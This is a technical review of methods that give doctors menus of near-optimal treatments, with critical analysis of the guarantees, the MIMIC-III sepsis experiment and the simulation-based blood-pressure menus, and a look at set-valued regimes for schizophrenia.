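Tang and colleagues suggest learning the optimal values either with a separate run of Q-learning or alongside the worst-case values.

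### When a solution exists

Tang and colleagues prove that the near-greedy rule has exactly one solution if no state can recur and no reward is negative. The proof follows the same backward order as the table. Nothing remains to be earned in a final state, so the limit holds there. Now take an earlier state s and suppose that the limit holds in every state that can follow it. For any action in s,

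W(s, a) ≥ r(s, a) + γ (1 − ζ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) = ζ r(s, a) + (1 − ζ) Q∗(s, a)

Since the reward is nonnegative, the right side is at least (1 − ζ) Q∗(s, a). For the optimal action, this bound equals the threshold, so the optimal action always passes and the menu is never empty. Every action that passes meets the limit, including the worst one. The later menus are already fixed, so s has only one possible menu. The same argument then applies to the state before s.

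They also prove that the learning algorithm converges to this solution under the usual conditions for temporal-difference learning. Every state-action pair must come up infinitely often, and the randomness in the rewards must be bounded. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the estimates could stop moving before they reach the right values.

The convergence proof does not cover actions that lie exactly on the threshold, as both B's in the ten-decision example do. The estimates start at zero and approach 4.95 from below, so the learner never permits B with five decisions left, even with the exact V∗. It permits B with six left instead, and then permits no second B. Raising the limit to 1.01% restores both. Exact ties are rare in real data, but an action close to the threshold can keep entering and leaving the set for a long time.

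### Why cycles cause trouble

If a state can recur, the rule may have no solution. The diabetes example has none at a limit of 0.1%. Suppose the menu for a patient whose diabetes is out of control contains only injections. Prescribing tablets once would lose 0.035%, which is within the limit, so the rule requires adding them to the menu. But once they are on it, a doctor can prescribe them every time and lose 0.24%, which exceeds the limit, so the rule requires removing them. A learner that follows the rule keeps adding and removing tablets.

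Tang and colleagues illustrate this with the two-state example described earlier. With a limit of 20%, stepping back from the goal meets the limit while it is outside the set of allowed actions, but adding it to the set makes it fail.

In both cases, a menu of injections alone is safe because it meets the limit, and the full search would return it. The near-greedy rule has no solution because it also requires every excluded action to fail the test.

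Tang and colleagues propose that the state include the time or the number of earlier visits, so that no state can recur. This restores the guarantee but divides the data among many more states. Their sepsis model has 750 health states and up to 18 four-hour steps per patient, so adding the step number would give as many as 13,500 states.

### Tests with a known answer

Tang and colleagues compared the rule with Milani Fard and Pineau's mixed-integer program on two small models, each with four decision states and four actions per state. One is a chain in which every action leads to the next state, and the other is a cyclic chain in which two of the four actions lead back. They gave both methods the exact model, so this comparison tests the rule but not learning from data. The table gives the average number of actions per menu.

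| Loss limit | Chain, near-greedy | Chain, largest possible | Cyclic chain, near-greedy | Cyclic chain, largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4% | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | Did not converge | 2 |

In the chain, the near-greedy menus were one action short of the largest possible size at limits of 3% and 4%. In the cyclic chain, they were as large as possible at limits up to 10%, but the calculation never converged at limits from 20% to just below 100%. Other tests with cycles showed the same pattern, and the calculation was unstable when the limit was loose or the discount factor was close to 1. A loose limit allows actions that greatly lower later values, and a high discount factor gives those values more weight.

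A larger test used an 8 × 8 grid in which a character has to reach a goal without falling into water. The conservative policy offered no alternatives. The shortcut of permitting every action whose Q∗ is close to the best exceeded the loss limit at settings below 4%, and its sets were only slightly larger than the near-greedy ones, which stayed within the limit.

### The sepsis model

The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. Of the 20,940 patients, 2,883 (about 14%) died in hospital. Tang and colleagues used 70% of the patients for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. From each patient's record, they extracted a set of 48 measurements every four hours, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. A clustering algorithm grouped similar sets into the 750 health states, and two further states represent discharge and death.

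Doctors treating sepsis decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each has five dose levels, which gives 25 possible combinations, or actions. The model allows an action in a state only if the training data contain it there at least five times. The reward is 100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99 per four-hour step.

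The training consisted of a million replays of randomly drawn patient records, first with Q-learning to estimate the optimal values and then with the near-greedy algorithm for limits between 0 and 10%. With a 5% limit, half the states had more than one permitted action.

A critical care physician who co-wrote the paper helped interpret the menus. Most recommendations involved fluids alone. The menus often grouped similar fluid volumes together and, when fluids were low, similar vasopressor doses. More surprisingly, the menus also listed very high doses of both as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients who receive such doses may be so ill that their outcomes would be similar without either treatment.

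Weak data could also make the sets large. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *Evaluating the Predictability of Sepsis Disease Progression with Dynamics Models*, propose that sepsis records may contain too little variety in actions and outcomes for reinforcement learning to work well. In their preliminary results, information about what the clinicians did did not significantly improve predictions. If the effects of treatments can't be estimated from the records, many treatments will look equivalent, and the sets will be large even if some treatments are much better than others.

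### A proportional limit with negative values

Tang and colleagues chose a proportional limit to protect very sick patients, but the sepsis rewards complicate this. Survival earns 100 and death earns −100, so without discounting, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90 and one with a 55% chance has a value of 10. A 5% limit allows losses of 4.5 and 0.5, respectively. The table converts these losses into reductions in the chance of survival and compares them with the reductions allowed when death earns 0.

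| Best chance of survival | Lowest chance allowed, death = −100 | Lowest chance allowed, death = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.75% | 90.25% |
| 75% | 73.75% | 71.25% |
| 55% | 54.75% | 52.25% |
| 25% | No action passes | 23.75% |

The two scales rank all treatments identically, but a 5% limit has a different effect on each. With death at −100, a patient whose best chance of survival is below 50% has a negative optimal value. The threshold is then higher than that value (−47.5 for an optimal value of −50), so even the best action fails to meet it. Tang and colleagues handle such states by returning to the ordinary Q-learning target. The method therefore gives no guarantee about the menus for the sickest patients, although they were part of the reason for choosing a proportional limit.

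The scale also affects the finding that healthier states had larger menus on average. The limit allows nine times as much loss at a value of 90 as at a value of 10, which would enlarge healthier patients' menus even if treatment choices mattered equally for all patients. Tang and colleagues suppose that these choices matter less for stable patients, which may also be true.

Yazzourh and Moodie (2026), in *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, avoid empty menus by making the permitted loss a proportion of the best value's magnitude. For a value of −50 and a 5% limit, the threshold becomes −52.5, which the best action passes. But once values are negative, the permitted loss grows as patients get sicker. On the sepsis scale, a patient with a 5% chance of survival has a value of −90, so the permitted loss is 4.5, which would cut the chance of survival to 2.75%. Setting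 the reward for death to 0 would solve the problem more simply, because no value could be negative and the limit would be a proportion of the chance of survival.

### Scoring the menus on past patients

Nobody treated patients according to these menus, so Tang and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate how well the menus would have worked. This method uses records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way, and gives more weight to those whose treatment agreed with the policy being evaluated. They used two versions, both of which combine this weighting with learned value estimates. Because a patient's treatment rarely agrees with a strict policy at every step, they evaluated a softened policy that picks from the menu 99% of the time and picks other actions 1% of the time.

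| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated optimal policy | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Menus with a 5% limit | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The doctors' own treatment had an average observed result of 73.1. Tang and colleagues report a loss of roughly 5–8% from using menus, close to the 5% limit, but the losses calculated from their figures are 8.0% with one method and 2.7% with the other.

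The evaluation also assumes a particular way of choosing from the menu. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of assumption explicit by defining the value of a set through a choice function, a model of how the clinician picks from it. The softened policy is one such function and spreads its choices over the menu. A doctor who always made the worst permitted choice would do at least as badly. If the estimate of 8.0% is right, the menus break the 5% limit even without assuming the worst choices.

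All of these estimates are open to doubt. A value of 92 corresponds to a mortality of about 4%, compared with about 14% in the records. It is hard to believe that better doses of fluids and vasopressors would prevent seven in ten deaths. Park and colleagues note that retrospective evaluations of sepsis policies show lower mortality, while studies with clinicians suggest that the recommendations are often spurious. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of off-policy evaluation and say that their main aim was to see whether the method could learn reasonable alternatives.

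### What the guarantee leaves out

The sepsis experiment does not meet the conditions of the theorems, because patients can return to an earlier health state and death has a negative reward. The step sizes also shrank exponentially, so their sum is finite. Tang and colleagues report that the estimates levelled off, but step sizes that shrink this fast make estimates level off whether or not they are correct.

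Even a model that met every condition would leave a larger gap. The theorems take V∗ as given, whereas in practice it comes from the same patients as the menus. The missing term is easy to write down. Suppose that every estimate of V∗(s) and W(s, a) is within e of the truth. The worst-case value is then guaranteed to be only

W(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) V∗(s) − (2 − ζ) e

For a patient with an optimal value of 80 and a 5% limit on loss, the guaranteed minimum is 76. If the estimates can be wrong by 5 points, the guaranteed minimum falls to 66.25, which is 17% below the optimal value.

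Errors of 5 points are possible here. If 14% of patients die, the average final reward of five patients has a standard error of about 31 points. Temporal-difference learning has a smaller error because it also uses information from other patients who reached the same next states, but five patients still give only a rough idea of which states follow a treatment. V∗ also tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy estimates, and an action whose patients happened to do well is more likely to get onto a menu.

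Learning without a model does not remove this problem. When Q-learning replays a fixed record and keeps a separate estimate for every state-action pair, its estimates approach the optimal values of the model built by counting the record's transitions. The sepsis experiment worked this way, so its optimal values depend on the same sparse counts as an explicit model. Song and Marrero therefore group the method with those that give a guarantee within one underlying MDP, and warn that menus near-optimal in one model may exceed the limit in another.

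### Later work

Three of the four authors later worked on a treatment system that leaves some choices to the doctor in a different way. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 36,570 hospital stays to learn when to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. The system makes one yes-or-no decision per day and has 60 health states. In 36 of them, the choice was estimated to have little effect on the outcome, so the system leaves it to the doctor. In 22 states it recommends what most doctors already did, and in the other two it recommends the opposite.

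Leaving a yes-or-no decision to the doctor is equivalent to offering a menu with both options, but Lee and colleagues did not use the near-greedy rule or limit the worst-case loss. They chose the cutoff for leaving a decision open based on its estimated performance, and their evaluation assumes that doctors in those 36 states keep choosing as they did before. They also discouraged the learner from using actions that are rare in the data or have uncertain results. The 2020 method did this only by requiring five observations.

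Without the open choices, no candidate policy agreed with enough past treatment decisions to be evaluated reliably. The policy that included them reduced estimated mortality in the test data from 6.2% to 5.7%, a much smaller gain than in the sepsis study, though the treatment and patients were different. Lee and colleagues consider even this result preliminary and say it needs testing on new patients.

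Yazzourh and Moodie build on the 2020 method more directly. They object that it relies on interacting with the environment. The algorithm as written does, but the sepsis experiment only replayed records. Their method estimates values by regression, starting from the last treatment stage. They look for near-best actions at only one stage, close to the end, because the number of treatment plans would grow exponentially if they did so at every stage. The method therefore doesn't account for a doctor who repeatedly chooses a slightly inferior treatment.

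Yazzourh and Moodie tested the method on a simulated cancer treatment with monthly doses over six months, training on 500 patients and testing on 5,000. The alternative plans did almost as well as the optimal one, even with a tolerance of 90%. They conclude that many plans are nearly equivalent in this simulation, which they describe as intentionally simple. Allowing alternatives at only one point may also have kept the plans similar.

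For real data, they suggest setting the tolerance to the typical size of the estimation error, so that a treatment counts as near-optimal when it cannot be distinguished from the best using the data. This accounts for the error that the 2020 theorems omit, but it changes what the tolerance means. A hospital with fewer patients would have larger errors in its estimates and would therefore offer more treatments, including some that might be much worse than the best.

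## Sets chosen by statistical comparison

Yazzourh and Moodie suggest setting the tolerance to the size of the estimation error, which amounts to keeping every treatment that the data cannot distinguish from the best one. *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Marrero, Lavieri and colleagues, 2021) does this with a formal statistical test at every decision. The method simulates each action many times and keeps it in the set unless its results are significantly worse than those of the action that appears best. The analyst chooses a significance level but sets no limit on the loss.

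### Simulating each action

The method covers problems with a fixed number of decisions. It needs a program that takes a state, an action and a random number and returns a reward and a next state. Starting at the last decision and working backward, the program simulates every action N times in every state. Each run gives one observation:

reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

The estimated action value, Q̂(s, a), is the average of the N observations. The highest average in a state becomes the estimated value of that state, which the program uses to estimate action values one decision earlier. This is backward induction with averages in place of exact expectations. Each run covers a single step rather than a patient's whole course, so many processors can share the work.

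In the diabetes example, half of the runs for tablets end with the patient's diabetes in control and give 28.83, and the other half give 28.53. Over many runs the average approaches 28.68, the Q∗ value of tablets. The difference between the control treatment's average and the average for another treatment therefore estimates a one-step loss.

### Comparing every action with a control

The test is a type of multiple comparison with a control, which Charles Dunnett introduced in 1955. A control is a standard treatment against which researchers compare all the others. In the 2021 method, the control is the action that appears best.

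Testing each alternative separately would exclude too many. Suppose that 20 alternatives are all exactly as good as the control. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% risk of a wrong exclusion, the chance of wrongly excluding at least one alternative would be 64%. A simultaneous procedure widens the margins until this chance is 5%.

Dunnett's procedure assumes that results follow a normal distribution and vary equally for all treatments. Marrero and colleagues avoid both assumptions by working out the margin from the simulation itself:

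1. Divide the runs for each action into batches of K runs.
2. Choose the control from the results of one batch, and leave that batch out of the comparison. M batches remain.
3. In each remaining batch, compute a studentised difference for every alternative. This is the control's lead in that batch minus its lead over all batches, divided by the standard error of the lead within the batch.
4. Record the largest studentised difference in each batch.
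5. Find the value d that 95% of these M records do not exceed. This is the quantile for a significance level α of 5%.
6. Keep every action whose average trails the control's by no more than d times the standard error of the overall lead.

Leaving out a batch in step 2 prevents a bias. If an action were chosen as the control partly because of lucky results, including those results in the comparison would make the alternatives look worse than they are. The analyst can also choose the control by running a separate simulation or solving the model exactly.

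Dividing by the standard error in step 3 puts steady and erratic treatments on the same scale. Taking the largest value in step 4 makes the margin wide enough for all comparisons at once. In symbols, step 6 keeps action a if

Q̂(s, control) − Q̂(s, a) ≤ d √[(v(control) + v(a)) / M]

where v is the variance of an action's batch averages.

An invented example has three treatments and 20 batches of 100 runs each. The overall averages are 10.00 for the control, 9.98 for treatment B and 9.95 for treatment C. Single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, so batch averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0025.

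In one batch the averages are 10.06 for the control, 9.94 for B and 9.96 for C. The control leads B by 0.12 in this batch and by 0.02 overall, a deviation of 0.10. The standard error within the batch is √[(0.25 + 0.25) / 100] = 0.071, so the studentised difference is 1.4 for B. It is 0.7 for C, so the record for this batch is 1.4.

If the 19th smallest of the 20 records is 1.90, the margin is 1.90 × √[(0.0025 + 0.0025) / 20] = 0.030. B stays in the set because it trails by only 0.02, and C is excluded because it trails by 0.05.

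If single runs of C had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the margin for C would be about 0.088 and C would stay in the set. The test is therefore more likely to keep a treatment with variable results than one with steady results, even if both have the same average loss.

### A sample-size formula without the gap

The comparison works as intended only if the control really is a best action. Marrero and colleagues give a number of runs that is supposed to ensure this with probability at least 1 − β:

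N ≥ 2κ² log(A / β)

A is the number of actions and κ is an upper limit on the total discounted reward from that decision on. With 21 actions, κ = 10 and β = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,530 runs.

The formula cannot be right, because it omits the difference between the best action and the others. Ranking two nearly equal treatments takes far more runs than ranking two very different ones. Song and Marrero disprove the formula with the two treatments mentioned earlier, whose success rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points. With A = 2, κ = 1 and β = 0.01, the formula gives eleven runs per treatment, which should keep the risk of error below 1%, but the risk is at least 41%.

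Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their expected values, gives a corrected version for a single decision. If Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best,

N ≥ 2κ² log(A / β) / Δ²

A gap of 0.001 then requires about 10.6 million runs instead of eleven. The original formula is safe only if the gap is at least 1.

The error matters little when the gap is tiny, since the wrong control is then almost as good as the right one. But the formula does not protect against a control that is meaningfully worse, and a poor control lets more poor alternatives into the set. The separate result that the right control is identified with enough runs does not depend on the formula.

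### Blood-pressure drugs for 16.72 million adults

Marrero and colleagues applied the method to Black and White adults aged 50 to 54 in a US national health survey from 2009 to 2016. The sample excludes people with a history of heart attack, stroke or congestive heart failure, and represents 16.72 million people. In the model, a doctor prescribes up to five blood-pressure drugs once a year for ten years. Each drug can be given at a standard or half dose, which makes 21 choices. A drug at the standard dose is assumed to lower the risk of coronary heart disease by 13% and of stroke by 21%.

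The reward is 1 for each year before a cardiovascular event or death, less 0.002 for each drug at the standard dose and 0.001 for each at half dose. For patients who reach the end of the ten years, their remaining life expectancy is added to the reward. The discount factor is 0.97 and the significance level is 5%.

One example patient is a 54-year-old white man with mildly raised blood pressure who does not smoke or have diabetes. His menus contain four to seven choices, depending on the year, and range from no drugs to two drugs at the standard dose plus a third at half dose. Under the 2017 US guidelines, he would receive no drugs until the tenth year. Patients who smoke or have diabetes have narrower menus with stronger treatment, because high-risk patients lose more from weak treatment.

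Marrero and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a menu that includes two strengths of treatment also includes every strength between them. The conditions include having enough runs and that stronger treatment improves expected results without making them more variable. Doctors may find such a range easier to use than a scattered list, and the program can skip the remaining treatments in one direction once one has failed the comparison.

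To see what doctors might achieve with the menus, the researchers evaluated three habits: always choosing the best treatment on the menu, the one with the median number of drugs, or the one with the fewest. The last represents doctors who worry that patients will not take many pills. The table compares the results with those of no treatment.

| Treatment plan | Life-years saved (millions) | Cardiovascular events prevented (thousands) |
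|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 3.02 | 180 |
| Best on the menu | 2.92 | 176 |
| Median number of drugs | 2.55 | 154 |
| Fewest drugs | 1.75 | 103 |
| 2017 guidelines | 1.83 | 110 |

Choosing the best treatment on the menu achieves 97% of the exact optimum. The 3% shortfall occurs because the simulation runs did not always identify the best treatment.

Always prescribing the fewest drugs on the menu loses 1.27 million life-years, or 42% of the possible benefit. The loss is about 28 days per person, averaged over the whole population, including the many people with normal blood pressure, whom hardly any plan treats. Each of these prescriptions tested as not significantly worse than the control, but together they save fewer life-years than the guidelines do.

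### Simulation error and model error

A simulated average can differ from what would happen to real patients because the program ran only a limited number of times (simulation error) and because the analysts estimated the probabilities from a limited number of patients (model error). Running the program more times reduces simulation error but not model error.

The test measures only simulation error. All batches come from the same estimated model, so the differences between them depend on the number of runs, not the number of patients. For the diabetes example, the table gives the chance that tablets stay on the menu with injections as the control, if the program is given the exact values of the next state and uses a quantile of 1.645.

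| Runs per treatment | Margin | Chance that tablets stay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.1% |

The true one-step loss of tablets in this model is 0.010 in every row. An analyst who runs the program overnight instead of for a few minutes will drop tablets from the set, even though the longer run provides no new information about diabetes.

Suppose the success rates of 50% and 60% came from 200 patients per treatment. The standard error of the difference between the rates is about 5 percentage points, or 0.015 in the one-step loss. The patient data cannot show which treatment is better, but after 10,000 runs the test selects only injections.

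Marrero and colleagues give limited data as one reason for offering sets. They also advise doctors who have little confidence in the model to use a smaller significance level, such as 1% or 5%, which enlarges the sets. But the size of the increase depends on the number of runs, so it may have little to do with how wrong the model is. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they describe the method as suited to a well-calibrated model and leave disagreement about the model's inputs to future work.

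The researchers in the blood-pressure study could have avoided simulation error. They had the model's transition probabilities and used them to compute the exact optimum as a benchmark, and the same calculation gives every one-step loss. With enough more runs, almost all of their menus would shrink to a single treatment. Simulation is more useful when a model exists only as a program and nobody can write down its probabilities.

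A treatment may be much worse than the control even if the difference is not statistically significant. In the three-treatment example, B trails the control by 0.02 with a margin of 0.03, so its true disadvantage could plausibly be 0.05. A doctor who accepts losses of at most 0.04 would need a test for whether the disadvantage is smaller than that, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. Additional runs have the opposite effect on this test, because greater precision lets more of the truly acceptable treatments pass. But applying the test at each decision would limit only the one-step loss, and these losses add up over successive decisions.

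### Comparing treatments with clinical guidelines

Marrero (2022), in *Simulation-Based Sets of Similar-Performing Actions in Finite Markov Decision Process Models*, uses the treatment recommended by clinical guidelines as the control instead of the apparent optimum. Marrero calculates the value of the next state assuming that the doctor follows the guidelines from then on. The test is two-sided, so an action stays in the set only if it is neither significantly worse nor significantly better than the guideline treatment.

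This makes sense for a hospital that wants alternatives equivalent to the guidelines, but it also excludes treatments that are too much better than the guidelines to count as equivalent. There may be many of these, since the exact optimum in the 2021 study saved 65% more life-years than the guidelines.

Marrero computed menus for four example patients, using the same 21 choices and ten years. For a 40-year-old with slightly elevated blood pressure, the guidelines recommend no drugs, and the menus contain two to five choices. For a 40-year-old with stage 1 hypertension, which is higher blood pressure, the menus are considerably larger for the first seven years. In the eighth year, the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease passes 10%, the guidelines begin to recommend drugs, and the menu shrinks sharply. Menus are smaller again for a 40-year-old with stage 2 hypertension, and smallest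 for a 60-year-old with the same condition.

Marrero chose the number of runs by adding batches until the widest margin in the first year seemed to have converged. That margin was 0.012 years, or about four days, at 300 batches and 0.008 years at 500. Such margins keep shrinking toward zero as batches are added, so the choice of 300 batches partly determined how many treatments the menus contain.

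According to Marrero, the results imply that the first patient's expected outcomes over the next ten years do not differ significantly between no treatment and one half-dose drug. But each comparison changes the treatment for only one year and then returns to the guidelines. Song and Marrero acknowledge that this leaves the effect of repeated departures unresolved. If each departure reduced the expected outcome by 0.012 years, ten of them would reduce it by about 0.1 years after discounting, or more than a month.

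### Testing the cumulative loss

Song and Marrero tested whether menus from this kind of comparison keep the cumulative loss within 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. They used the apparent optimum as the control, as in 2021, and ran 153,600 simulations of each action in 300 batches of 512. They then calculated the exact loss under the worst choices the menus allowed.

The first tests used small models with known correct answers. In 200 repetitions of a single decision between two equally good actions, the procedure wrongly excluded one of them 12 times at the 5% level and 20 times at the 10% level, close to the intended rates.

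With ten decisions and a 5% significance level, the comparisons were all correct in only 110 of 200 repetitions. The significance level applies to each state and decision separately, and ten independent comparisons that are each correct 95% of the time are all correct only about 60% of the time. Even so, the cumulative loss exceeded the limit in only two repetitions, presumably because there were enough runs to exclude most of the inferior actions.

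In a model with two decisions, the procedure excluded an optimal action in 195 of 200 repetitions. With the exact values of the next state, it did so in only 33. Every batch uses the same estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is too high, it raises the results in all batches alike, so the error does not show up in the differences between batches, and adding more batches cannot fix it.

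The cumulative loss exceeded the limit far more often among the 244 patients described earlier, for 203 of them at the 5% level. Song and Marrero selected patients who differed as much as possible in risk, age and other characteristics, so this share does not apply to the general population.

A rough calculation suggests why 153,600 runs were not enough. If a patient has a 1% chance of dying in a given year and would lose 20 years of life, single runs have a standard deviation of about 2 years, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.007. With a quantile of 2.5, the margin is 0.018. Each of the patient's ten decisions could therefore use up more than half of the limit.

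Changing the significance level to 10% shrank the menus only slightly, from 9.68 to 9.56 treatments per health state and year, and 201 patients still had menus that exceeded the limit. But the number of patients who lost an optimal treatment rose from 14 to 43.

Most of the treatments on the menus were acceptable. For all 244 patients, Song and Marrero found a smaller selection from the same menus that stayed within the limit and still offered choices. At the 5% level, these selections kept on average 8.26 of the 9.68 treatments. The significance test could not identify the few treatments that had to be removed to stay within the limit.

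They also allowed each patient's future blood pressure and cholesterol to differ from the forecast, and checked the same menus against every case in the allowed range.

| Range around the forecast | Patients whose menus stay within the limit | Patients with a safe selection that offers choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 244 |
| Half the standard range | 18 | At least 230 |
| Standard range | 2 | At least 189 |
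| Twice the standard range | 0 | At least 151 |

The test produces the same menus in every row because its simulations always use the central forecast. Uncertainty about the forecast therefore cannot change the menus, even when it makes almost all of them unsafe.

### Sets that contain the best treatment plan

When the observations come from patients in a trial instead of a simulation, wide margins do reflect a shortage of evidence. Ertefaie, Wu and colleagues (2016) apply statistical comparison to trial data in *Identifying a set that contains the best dynamic treatment regimes*. A dynamic treatment regime is a complete plan, such as "start with therapy, and add a drug if symptoms have not improved after eight weeks". Their method is for two-stage plans, in which the second choice can depend on everything that has happened to the patient.

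Marrero and colleagues consider their own method similar but statistically more powerful, because they choose a control in advance. If any of eight plans could be the best, there are 28 pairs to compare, but comparing a single control with the others takes only seven comparisons, which allows narrower margins. Choosing the control in advance is easier in a simulation, which can easily generate another batch of data. In a trial, the analysts would have to set aside some patients to make that choice.

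When complete plans are compared, each plan's estimated result includes the treatment at both stages, so a doctor who picks a plan and follows it does not face an additional loss from later choices. This no longer holds if the doctor switches plans between stages, since the combination may not be in the set. A small trial may also leave poor plans in the set along with the best one.

### Competing outcomes in schizophrenia

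A set of treatments can also be useful when patients have different priorities. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, consider treatments that affect two outcomes, such as symptoms and weight. Combining the outcomes into one score would require a fixed exchange rate between them, and no single rate suits every patient. They instead ask clinicians for the smallest difference in each outcome that would matter if everything else were equal.

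With two treatments and two outcomes, the method recommends only one treatment if it is better by at least a fixed amount on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it recommends both. A doctor gets a choice when the treatments hardly differ or when each is clearly better on a different outcome. With a single outcome, the rule becomes the familiar shortcut of permitting every action within a fixed distance of the best.

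This rule uses clinical rather than statistical differences. The method treats the estimated effects as exact, so a small trial and a large one with the same estimates would give the same menus.

Choosing a menu for the first stage of a two-stage treatment is harder, because the results of each first-stage treatment depend on what the doctor later picks from the second menu. Laber and colleagues consider simple rules for the later choice that compare a weighted sum of patient characteristics with a threshold. They work out a first-stage menu for each rule and combine all of these menus, so a treatment is left out only if no rule would justify it. This preserves more choice than Milani Fard and Pineau's approach of planning for the worst later choices, but it does not limit the loss if the doctor departs from the rule that justified the treatment.

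Laber and colleagues tried the method on CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Patients started on one of five drugs and could switch to another if the first failed to control symptoms or had unacceptable side effects. The outcomes were symptoms and body mass index, both measured in percentiles, and a difference of 5 percentile points counted as meaningful.

The analysis compared olanzapine with three other drugs among 295 patients who switched because of side effects. For a patient in the middle of both scales, olanzapine improved symptoms by an estimated 6.5 points but worsened body mass index by 8.0. Both differences are above 5, and one favors olanzapine while the other favors the alternatives, so the menu included both options, as it did for every patient in this group.

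The analysis compared clozapine with the alternatives for 56 patients whose first drug had not worked. Clozapine improved symptoms by 18.6 points for a typical patient and worsened body mass index by only 2.2, so most menus of recommended treatments contained clozapine alone. Patients in the leanest quarter had more than one option because the model predicted that clozapine would worsen their body mass index by more than 5 points. That prediction relies on an estimated interaction of −0.059 with a standard error of 0.053. The data are compatible with no interaction, in which case these patients would have received the same recommendation as the others.

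The first stage had 974 patients and compared perphenazine, an older drug, with four newer ones. The program found 61,659 possible rules for the second stage. For the paper's example patient, some of these rules led to a menu with only the newer drugs, and others led to a menu that also included perphenazine. The combined menu therefore offered both options.

Laber and colleagues also simulated how much such menus help. When 80% of patients had one clearly preferable treatment, doctors who always picked the worst option on the menu did better than doctors who had no menu and picked the better treatment 75% of the time. When only 10% of patients had a clearly preferable treatment, the menus excluded little and made almost no difference.

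*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) extends the approach to any number of treatments and decisions, and reports problems with the rule when there are three or more treatments. Its example has two outcomes, where higher is better and a difference of 0.5 matters.

| Treatment | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
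| 2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Treatment 1 eliminates treatment 2, which is much worse on the first outcome and only 0.3 better on the second. Treatment 2 eliminates treatment 3 for the same reason. But treatment 1 does not eliminate treatment 3, which is 0.7 better on the second outcome. If only treatments 1 and 3 exist, the menu contains both. Adding treatment 2 reduces the menu to treatment 1, so the invention of a new drug would remove an existing one from patients' options.

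Lizotte and Laber fix this with a stricter condition for elimination. A treatment is eliminated only if a rival is at least as good on every outcome and meaningfully better on at least one. All three treatments then remain, including treatment 2, which is 1.9 worse than treatment 1 on the first outcome and better by only 0.3 on another, a difference clinicians have already said does not matter.

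## A fixed performance floor when probabilities are known only as intervals

In the blood-pressure study by Marrero and colleagues, extra simulation runs narrowed the margins without adding any information about patients. A method that accounts for limited data must use the number of patients behind each probability. Robust control does this by keeping every model that the data cannot rule out and planning for the worst of them. When a person chooses actions from menus, this approach can guarantee that the expected total reward will not fall below a fixed number, the performance floor, whatever they pick and whichever of these models is true.

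### From counts to intervals

Suppose that 100 patients took tablets and that 50 of them had their blood sugar in control a year later. The estimated probability is 0.5, but the true one could easily be 0.45 or 0.55. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large error is. With n observations, the chance that the estimate misses the true probability by c or more is at most

2 exp(−2nc²)

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) derives the width of a confidence interval by setting this chance equal to a permitted error rate δ and solving for c:

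c = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

For a 95% interval, δ is 0.05 and the half-width c is 0.136 at 100 observations and 0.014 at 10,000. Halving the width requires four times as many patients. The interval for tablets runs from 0.36 to 0.64. If 60 of another 100 patients recovered control with injections, their interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74. The two intervals overlap, so the data do not show which treatment is better. With five observations, the minimum for an action in the sepsis model of Tang and colleagues, the half-width is 0.61 and the interval rules out very little.

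Hoeffding's formula gives the same width whatever the observed frequency, so its intervals are wider than necessary for rare events. If none of 100 patients has a stroke, its upper limit on the stroke risk is 13.6%. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the exact distribution of counts and gives an upper limit of only 3.6%. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses this method in all its experiments because the intervals are typically tighter. When the data contain no example of an action in some state, *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives every possible next state an interval from just above 0 to 1.

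These intervals account only for sampling error. If doctors gave injections mainly to sicker patients, and the records do not show who was sicker, the interval is centered on a biased estimate, and more data will narrow it without removing the bias.

### All intervals at once

A guarantee about the whole model requires every interval to contain its true probability. If even one misses, such as the interval for the risk of a fatal side effect, performance can fall below the floor. The error rates accumulate as they do in repeated significance tests, so 50 independent 95% intervals would all contain their true probabilities only about 8% of the time.

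The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) divide the total error rate equally among all transitions to obtain a set of models that contains the true one with the required probability. They assume analysts already know which transitions are possible.

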